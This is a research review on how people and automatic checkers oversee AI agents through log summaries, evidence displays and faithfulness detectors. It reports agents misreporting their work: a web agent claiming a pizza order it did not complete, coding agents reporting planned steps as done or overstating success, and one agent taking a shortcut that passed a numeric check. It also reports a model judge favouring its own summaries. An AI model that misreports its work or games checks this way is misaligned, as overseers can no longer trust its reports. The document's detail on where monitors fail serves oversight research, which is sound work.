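Ledgers and graphs describe one trajectory or project at a time. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models across millions of conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then names and describes each group. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can explore. It helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines.

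To check Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can estimate how common a topic is, but it does not show whether an individual summary is accurate.

Clio also omits information by design. It prompts the model to leave out private details and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. The minimum group size could also hide serious misuse by one person, so Clio is better suited to studying widespread patterns than to investigating rare incidents.

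Anthropic's monitoring of computer use fills part of that gap by summarising a user's interactions together. Sumers and colleagues explain that clicking a button may be harmless once but part of an advertising fraud when repeated thousands of times. They give accuracy figures for the first-stage summaries but say the combined reports are harder to assess because they contain more abstract inferences. They call the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" without giving an error rate.

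Artificial cases could help measure what such reports omit. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic already test the monitors of their internal agents on transcripts constructed to contain a harmful action. If evaluators fed such transcripts into a layered system, they could see which stage omitted the action.

### Prose, fixed fields or excerpts

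Free prose preserved details best in the ledger tests, but it leaves the writer to decide how to describe each action. Fixed fields make records easier to compare, but their effect depends on which fields the designer chooses. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody has specified in advance, reduces each agent action to two lines of about ten words. The first line states the action, and the prompt forbids describing a failed action as a success, which guards against one dangerous kind of drift. But the prompt also excludes the content of successful outputs, which held much of the evidence in the computer-use tests. The second line gives the agent's inferred motive, which the log may not establish, so a reader could mistake a guess for a recorded fact.

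Original excerpts keep the wording and certainty of the source, including any false statement the agent made. They also take longer to read than a summary, so several systems add links between them. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) turns a log into a graph that shows which tool call produced each file or result and which later calls used it. *LEDGER* (2026) lets a reviewer trace a claim in an agent's report to the evidence and to any check the agent ran. The paper describes the graph as an aid to review that does not replace the source evidence.

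A link to a log record is only as reliable as the record itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from claim to source. The descriptions it reviewed also did not show that anyone would notice an altered log.

Nagarajan and colleagues combined the designs for the computer-use trajectories. They trained a writer on example ledgers and had the reader return to the full trajectory whenever the writer failed to finish. This scored 0.844, compared with 0.896 for always rereading, and used about a quarter of the reader's tokens. The rule catches only failures that leave no ledger, so it misses finished ledgers that lack a crucial fact.

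## Whether human reviewers notice what a rewrite hides

The main tests of ledgers and evidence graphs used a model as the reader rather than a person. People can miss an error even when the evidence is on the screen. This happened in the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, with a pizza order that had three items in the agent's log but only two in the cart. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

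### Errors in plain view

All three studies used Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that misreported the order. In the first study, participants worked with its usual display of steps, summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of the attempts they completed with the agent, they got the pizza order wrong in one of nine, a search for tuna appetisers wrong in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices wrong in ten of twelve.

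In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The price also depends on whether the family lives in Washington State, and only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they did not.

Some participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and called that "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

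### Three shorter displays

Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. In the second study, twelve people used these displays to judge tasks the agent had already finished. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display gave a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the task's requirements, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

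| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible sequence of steps can include one that the agent carried out badly. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find. However, each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences between displays.

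### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full list of steps and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant the evidence showed it had not. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half the answers were wrong.

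When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was similar, at 37 of 48 correct judgements with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. The paper's averages for each kind of judgement imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers.

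Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new interface (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). The ticks may have contributed, because they repeated the agent's account. The researchers placed them by hand and followed the log even where it was wrong, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met got a green tick.

The links helped participants find the passages behind an answer, but not sources the agent had never opened. One participant said they could check certain facts but not whether the search was complete. Participants tended to check things with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

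A study of twelve people can show how reviewers go wrong, but it is too small to measure how often they do or to rule out a real effect on accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain (−0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations). A study would need roughly 140 independent judgements of wrong answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70% in the share of wrong answers caught, and this one had 24. The time saving is also uncertain because its interval includes zero. The interval for the effect on reviewers' confidence in their wrong judgements only just excludes zero, and it rests on 11 judgements per interface from the same twelve people.

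### Live pages as evidence

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a system that lets reviewers work directly with the evidence. The system divides a web agent's log into page visits. GPT-5.4 receives the user's question, the agent's answer and these visits, and selects the pages needed to trace how the agent reached its answer. It also copies the exact words or settings that matter, such as a search query or a filter.

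The software then reopens each page, repeats the agent's actions to restore what the agent saw, and highlights the copied words in red. The pages are live, so if the agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, a reviewer can change the location and see the right results.

On 96 tasks, HANSEL reduced the number of pages from 497 to 227. Two researchers had marked 211 pages as evidence, and the reported recall of 86.3% means HANSEL missed about 29 of them. Its instructions also tell the model to leave out failed and abandoned attempts. That suits someone checking an answer, but an overseer judging the agent's conduct may need to see those attempts.

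Fourteen people recruited at a research university used HANSEL for four tasks and a chat interface for four others. The chat interface gave the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. Both interfaces included the full list of steps. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had to submit the correct answer, which is harder than rejecting a wrong one.

The table shows the results alongside those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. The times for HANSEL and the chat interface cover only correct submissions.

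| | Magentic-UI, original | Magentic-UI, new | Chat with links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught or corrected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

HANSEL's effects on time and confidence were statistically significant, but its effect on accuracy was not.

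### Why the two studies largely agree

In both studies, easier access to the evidence made people faster and more confident, yet they still missed between a third and a half of the wrong answers. Both displays mainly show what the agent used to reach its answer, so it is easier to confirm the agent's steps than to notice what it should have done instead. Zhang and colleagues saw some participants check only that the agent had taken the expected actions before accepting the answer. They did not measure this reliance separately, and they report confidence only as an average over all answers, so it is unclear whether HANSEL made people more confident in wrong ones.

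HANSEL saved more time than the new display tested against the original Magentic-UI one, probably because the chat interface used as HANSEL's comparison left people with more work. A source link in the chat could open a page without the agent's filters, so participants had to repeat the search. Participants never left the interface in half of the correct trials with HANSEL, compared with 2 of 42 correct trials with the chat interface. The original Magentic-UI display already included every screenshot, so the new display had less work to save.

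HANSEL can expose one kind of gap, an answer that isn't based on any source. In a task about finding a wheelchair-accessible bar, an agent answered from "domain knowledge" without relying on any page. HANSEL would have no evidence to display, and the reviewer would know from the empty screen that the answer needed checking.

### How scientists and developers review agents

Participants in an experiment know that checking is their job. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary lab tasks. It gives detailed cases but no error rates.

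The team mostly audits runs after they finish. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to average, so the result fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked. A summary giving the resulting speeds would have passed a check of the numbers and hidden the fault.

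For quicker monitoring, the lead researcher looks at a plot of a walking fly's front legs, which should move alternately. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot misses some errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

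Scientists can also steer an agent by specifying the method in advance, but the team debated how much to specify. Scientists who write a detailed prompt may do the scientifically important part of the work themselves, while with a sparse prompt the agent has to make assumptions that somebody must check. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run.

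For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Passi worked on both projects, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The developers rarely watched agents work. When they reviewed the results, several judged them by the plan they had agreed with the agent, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. These habits are risky because coding agents sometimes report planned steps as completed, and a passing test may not cover the real program.

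### Do reviewers open source links?

One objection to source links is that people don't open them, so the links make a summary look trustworthy without anyone checking it. The interviews offer some support for this. One developer said they look at the plan and the result but don't go through the agent's work line by line, adding, "That's what everyone does." In the study of the three shorter displays, some participants did not look at every screenshot supporting a claim.

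One developer reads and approves every line of code that will become part of a larger system, so people may check more when the stakes are higher. In the HANSEL study, participants began with a source link in 24 of the 42 correct trials with the chat interface, and with an evidence page in 44 of the 46 correct trials with HANSEL. This suggests that people use evidence more readily when it is already on the screen.

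These figures describe people who had been asked to check. A researcher was present throughout, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged more checking than usual. None of these studies recorded how often people open links in their everyday work. An organisation could measure this by logging which links its reviewers open. It could also plant a few false claims to test whether opening the links helps reviewers catch them.

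### Confident wording

Researchers could test the effect of wording most directly by giving reviewers two summaries of the same log that differ only in how confident they sound, then recording who decides to investigate. Nobody appears to have published such a test. In the earlier experiment on product reviews, the summaries that made people more willing to buy differed from the originals in content as well as tone. Three experiments with other kinds of AI text are closer to this test.

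In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI model's explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text. Some explanations contained a planted error. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of explanations that had none. Participants could see the original image and text, so an overseer with only a summary would probably notice even fewer omissions.

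A confident tone reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one, which would lower a 50% chance to 38%. It had almost no effect on their agreement with the judgement or their stated trust in the system, so an organisation that only surveyed its reviewers about trust could miss the effect. But the analysis included explanations without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

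*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025) asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also shifted how strongly people held a belief, but were less likely to make them change sides.

Well-placed hedges can help people reject errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a task in which researchers added hedges only where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the correct ones did not change significantly. Misplaced hedges made people less likely to think a turn was correct. A summariser that deletes "may" could therefore remove a useful warning, and adding "may" to every sentence would not restore it.

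## How well automatic checkers catch drift

In the experiments with web agents, reviewers missed between a third and a half of the wrong answers. An automatic checker could read every rewrite before reviewers do and flag claims that the source record does not support. Researchers have mostly tested checkers on summaries of news and other documents. Two studies from 2026 tested them on coding agents' reports, where one checker worked well and the other failed.

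### How checkers work

In the invented example of the failing program, the log's claim that a stale cache "may" have caused the failure became, in the rewrite, a claim that it did. Whether a checker catches this change depends on its method.

Entailment checkers test whether one text follows from another. As *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) explains, they treat the source as the premise and the rewrite as the hypothesis. Researchers first used models trained on general entailment examples, but these models did poorly on summaries. FactCC (2020) was instead trained on sentences that its developers had deliberately altered, for example by swapping a name. SummaC (2022) compares each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the source and keeps the best match, so it can misjudge a claim that rests on two distant sentences. AlignScore (2023) was trained on a wider range of tasks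 and compares each sentence with longer stretches of the source.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues note in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) that current methods catch coarse errors such as a swapped name or a reversed negation. Changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order are harder to detect. An entailment checker should reject "the cache caused the failure" if the source doesn't support it, but may score the sentence well because its wording is so close to the source.

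Question-answering checkers, such as QAGS (2020) and QAFactEval (2022), pick a phrase in the rewrite and write a question that it answers. For the phrase "the cache", the question might be "What caused the failure?" A model then answers the question from the source, and the software compares the two answers. If the rewrite changes "the cache may have caused the failure" to "the cache caused the failure", both answers are "the cache", so the claim passes even though "may" is missing. The method is better at catching changes to names, dates and amounts than changes in certainty or tone.

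Other checkers split the rewrite into single facts, called atomic claims. FActScore (2023) measures the share of these claims that a knowledge source supports. MiniCheck (2024) is a model trained on artificial examples to judge whether a document supports a claim. These checkers can catch the missing "may" if the splitter keeps the rewrite's wording and the model treats the omission as an error. They can still miss misleading order or emphasis, as in the news summaries of the fire.

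A language-model judge can be instructed to compare the original and the rewrite on certainty, severity or anything else, but it may favour its own writing. Liu and colleagues had five models rate the faithfulness of summaries on a five-point scale. Human summaries outscored Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.49 points when Claude's ratings of its own summaries were excluded, and by 0.26 when they were included. Claude's was only one of five votes, so to move the average by 0.23 it must have rated its own summaries more than a point higher than the other four judges did. A judge could similarly favour reports by an agent built on the same model.

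None of these methods finds omissions if it starts from the claims in the rewrite. A question-answering checker can look for them by drawing its questions from the source and trying to answer them from the rewrite. A model judge can too, but its instruction has to specify which facts matter.

### The checkers' scores in October 2026

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) ran seven checkers on 6,461 texts in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The texts include FaithBench, in which ten models summarised 75 source passages. FaithBench is hard by design because it uses summaries on which popular checkers had disagreed. The table gives F1 scores for finding sentences with an unsupported passage. The third checker is a Llama 2 model trained on other examples from RAGTruth, which supplied the texts for the last two columns.

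| Checker | FaithBench | Summaries by older models | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth descriptions of structured data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.378 | 0.875 | 0.730 | 0.492 |
| AlignScore | 0.348 | 0.864 | 0.626 | 0.290 |
| Model trained on RAGTruth | 0.349 | 0.566 | 0.845 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.493 | 0.885 | 0.569 | 0.635 |

The high scores on summaries by older models are less impressive than they look. About 91% of those summaries contain an error, and they average only 20 words, so a checker that flagged every sentence would score about 0.91.

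The trained model did best on the kind of text it was trained on and much worse elsewhere. An organisation that buys a checker for its agents' logs would probably have the same problem, since few checkers are trained on logs. AlignScore flagged too many sentences when tested on structured data in JSON, and Huang and Lane suggest this was because its training data contained no such records. Tool calls often use JSON too, so AlignScore could make the same error on agents' logs.

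GPT-5-mini at least partly found 7,542 of the 10,066 marked passages (75%). A second model, GPT-5.4, sorted the 2,524 misses and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. If that sorting is correct, GPT-5-mini found about 89% of the genuine errors. But no person checked it, and a model may be biased towards agreeing with another model over the annotators. Overgeneralisation made up 40% of the remaining misses, more than any other kind of error, so checkers seem weak at catching a change that models often make to scientific findings.

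*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that wrong labels make detection harder, and that a basic model judge could compete with more elaborate checkers.

### An adjudicator that credited the agent too often

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether the claims in agents' reports were supported by the agents' logs. Fixed rules settled 45% of the claims, for example by searching the log for a file name, and a model called the adjudicator judged most of the rest. To test the adjudicator, the researchers judged 99 of the claims it had judged, working by hand and without seeing its verdicts.

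| | Adjudicator: supported | Adjudicator: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The verdicts matched on 29 + 26 = 55 claims, or 55.6%. Unrelated verdicts would also match sometimes. Both would be "supported" in 36/99 × 66/99 = 24.2% of cases and "unsupported" in 63/99 × 33/99 = 21.2%, for a total of 45.5% after rounding. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the adjudicator achieved:

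kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.19

The adjudicator caught only 26 of the 63 unsupported claims (41%). It was usually right when it flagged a claim (26 of 33), but more than half of the claims it approved were unsupported (37 of 66).

The researchers stratified the sample by the adjudicator's verdict, so the 41% catch rate may not hold for the whole collection. Suppose the adjudicator approved 90% of all claims, instead of the sample's 67%, with the same error rate for each verdict. Out of 1,000 claims, it would approve 900, about 505 of them unsupported, and flag 100, about 79 of them unsupported. It would then catch 79 of the 584 unsupported claims, or 14%.

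The adjudicator and the rules together rated 35.3% of claims unsupported. Because the adjudicator's errors favoured the agent, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat this figure as a lower bound.

### A detector that worked much better

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra and ran it on 419 reports by coding agents. FaithDetector receives a report and the trajectory that preceded it. It lists the report's checkable claims, compares each with the trajectory and returns a verdict with its evidence. Its instructions draw on categories of error the researchers had found in other sessions, such as overstated success and misattributed evidence.

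For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material with a plain prompt asking only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. The main measure, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the plain prompt 80.42%, a difference of 12.64 points (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49).

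The adjudicator's figures in this table come from the 99 hand-judged claims.

| | Adjudicator | Plain prompt | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad claims caught | 41% | 60% | 87% |
| Flags that were right | 79% | 79% | 91% |
| Macro-F1 | 56% | 80% | 93% |

In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, but the plain prompt did not. FaithDetector could also be too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before and the command normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

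### Why one succeeded and the other failed

FaithDetector and the plain prompt used the same model, reports and labels, so the 13-point gap comes from how the researchers instructed the model. The error categories may explain the gap, but so may the requirement that FaithDetector go through the report claim by claim. The plain prompt was one open question, which a model could answer after finding a few errors. Testing a version that went claim by claim without the categories would separate these effects.

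The adjudicator's poor result has more possible causes. Its task was harder, because the rules had already settled the claims that were easy to match. It also had less evidence, since it received a list of candidate actions while FaithDetector could read the tool results. A list of commands may show that the agent ran the tests but not that they passed. The model was probably weaker too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to extract claims and may also have used it as the adjudicator.

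The labels may matter as much as any of these. When an earlier round of hand coding allowed "partial", 77% of the judgements were "partial". Forcing a yes or no on such claims makes some disagreement inevitable. Yang and colleagues excluded claims that the records could not settle, which probably raised FaithDetector's score. A checker in everyday use would still have to deal with those claims. Running both checkers on the same claims, with the same evidence and labels, would show how much of the gap remains.

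### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate, the proportion of claims that are bad to begin with. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.24% of faithful ones, so:

share of flags that are right = (base rate × 0.8698) ÷ (base rate × 0.8698 + (1 − base rate) × 0.0224)

The table applies this to 10,000 claims.

| Base rate | Bad claims | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
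|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,740 | 179 | 91% |
| 5% | 500 | 435 | 213 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 87 | 222 | 28% |

The rate in the top row is close to that in Yang and colleagues' sample, where about one claim in five was unfaithful. If a more honest agent made one unfaithful claim in a hundred, seven in ten of the same checker's flags would be false alarms. The checker would still be useful, because a reviewer could find 87 unfaithful claims by reading 309 claims instead of 10,000. But a reviewer who keeps opening false alarms may start to dismiss the flags.

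The calculation assumes the checker's error rates stay the same, but they could rise if an honest agent's few remaining errors were subtle.

### Human summaries and outside knowledge

A checker's results also depend on what it accepts as evidence. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources were Chinese novels, scientific papers, news stories, recorded talks and EU laws. Three people ranked the six summaries of each of 1,820 sources without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the human summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They rated human summaries higher for faithfulness and information, but found GPT-5.4's and Claude's more coherent.

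The human summaries were already public, so the models might have seen them in training. The researchers therefore had people write 120 new ones without AI tools. The human lead in faithfulness grew on all five kinds of source.

Four automatic methods, including FActScore, then checked the summaries claim by claim. With both the source and web pages as evidence, human summaries scored an average of 0.04 to 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores with only the source as evidence.

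| Source | Human | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| Scientific papers | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| News stories | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| Recorded talks | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| EU laws | 0.850 | 0.787 |

For scientific papers, the models' summaries scored higher than the human ones. The human summaries were news articles for the general public, and their writers often added background that was true but not in the paper. The source-only check counted this background as an error. When the check used web pages as evidence, the human score rose to about the level of the other four sets.

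GPT-5.4 was the checker in all four methods, so it also graded its own summaries. Any preference for its own writing would have reduced the human writers' lead, which makes that lead more convincing.

For overseeing agents, it is usually best to check a rewrite only against its source, because a web page can confirm what a command normally does but not that the agent ran it. A checker that accepts outside knowledge might approve "the agent backed up the database first" because backing up is standard practice. The rewrite could still include background explanations for overseers who don't know the software, kept separate from its claims about the agent.

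Document length may also matter. When models judged summaries of scientific papers, the human lead in faithfulness was 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 for the longest third. Many agents' logs are far longer than a scientific paper.

### Does more reasoning make summaries less faithful?

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before it summarised how-to articles, scientific papers and tables. As reasoning increased from minimal to high, AlignScore fell steeply and SummaC fell slightly, while scores for similarity to human summaries stayed about the same. Yuan and Zhang conclude that a model can "over-think" its source and fill gaps that do not exist.

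The scores could instead be misleading, since both metrics are entailment-based and may reward copied wording. Across the prompting methods in the study, summaries that reworded the source more tended to have lower SummaC scores. If GPT-5 rephrases more when it reasons longer, its scores could fall without any loss of accuracy.

A second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives more reason to doubt automatic metrics. On scientific papers, raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens lowered AlignScore from 0.976 to 0.747 but raised SummaC from 0.476 to 0.532. At least one of these metrics must be a poor guide to whether those summaries became more faithful.

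A model judge did no better. For the five summarising methods that people also rated, the judge's faithfulness scores ranged from 4.96 to 4.99 out of 5, while people's average ratings ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. The judge scored GPT-5 slightly below a method that people rated much lower than GPT-5. Human raters did not compare GPT-5's summaries at different levels of reasoning, so nobody has confirmed the decline.

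Liu and colleagues had people rate summaries by models that had first listed a document's main claims and the evidence for them. Raters still judged human summaries more faithful in 65% of comparisons, down from 68% when the models skipped this step. The test used only 120 documents, so this small change may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that reasoning made the summaries less faithful.

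Reasoning seems to help models check summaries. In Huang and Lane's tests, turning it on raised GPT-5-mini's overall F1 for locating unsupported passages from 0.425 to 0.498, and a small Qwen model's from 0.298 to 0.442.

### What leaderboards measure

Vectara, a company that builds tools for answering questions from documents, has published a ranking of models since 2023 by how often their summaries contain unsupported content. Each model summarises the same private set of articles. Vectara's small checker, HHEM, scores each summary, and those scoring below 0.5 count as hallucinations. Vectara later replaced the articles with a harder set to challenge models such as GPT-5.

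The ranking can only be as good as its checker. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that HHEM struggled with summaries, where a long, otherwise accurate text may contain one small error. Checking one segment at a time helped considerably. Vectara's own researchers acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that trained checkers and model judges both still struggle.

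They therefore built a second leaderboard around FaithJudge, a model judge that is given the errors people have marked in other summaries of the same article. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for selected models from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are a poor guide to late 2026. FaithJudge also needs people to mark errors for every article, which would be expensive for logs that are new each day.

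An imperfect checker can also make models look more alike than they are. For example, if 5% of one model's summaries and 15% of another's are bad, a checker that catches 60% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 4% of good ones would flag 6.8% and 12.4%. The gap between the models would shrink from 10 points to 5.6. If the checker was also more lenient towards one model's style, the worse model could appear better. An organisation choosing a model to summarise its agents' logs would learn more by having people check a sample of each candidate's summaries of those logs.
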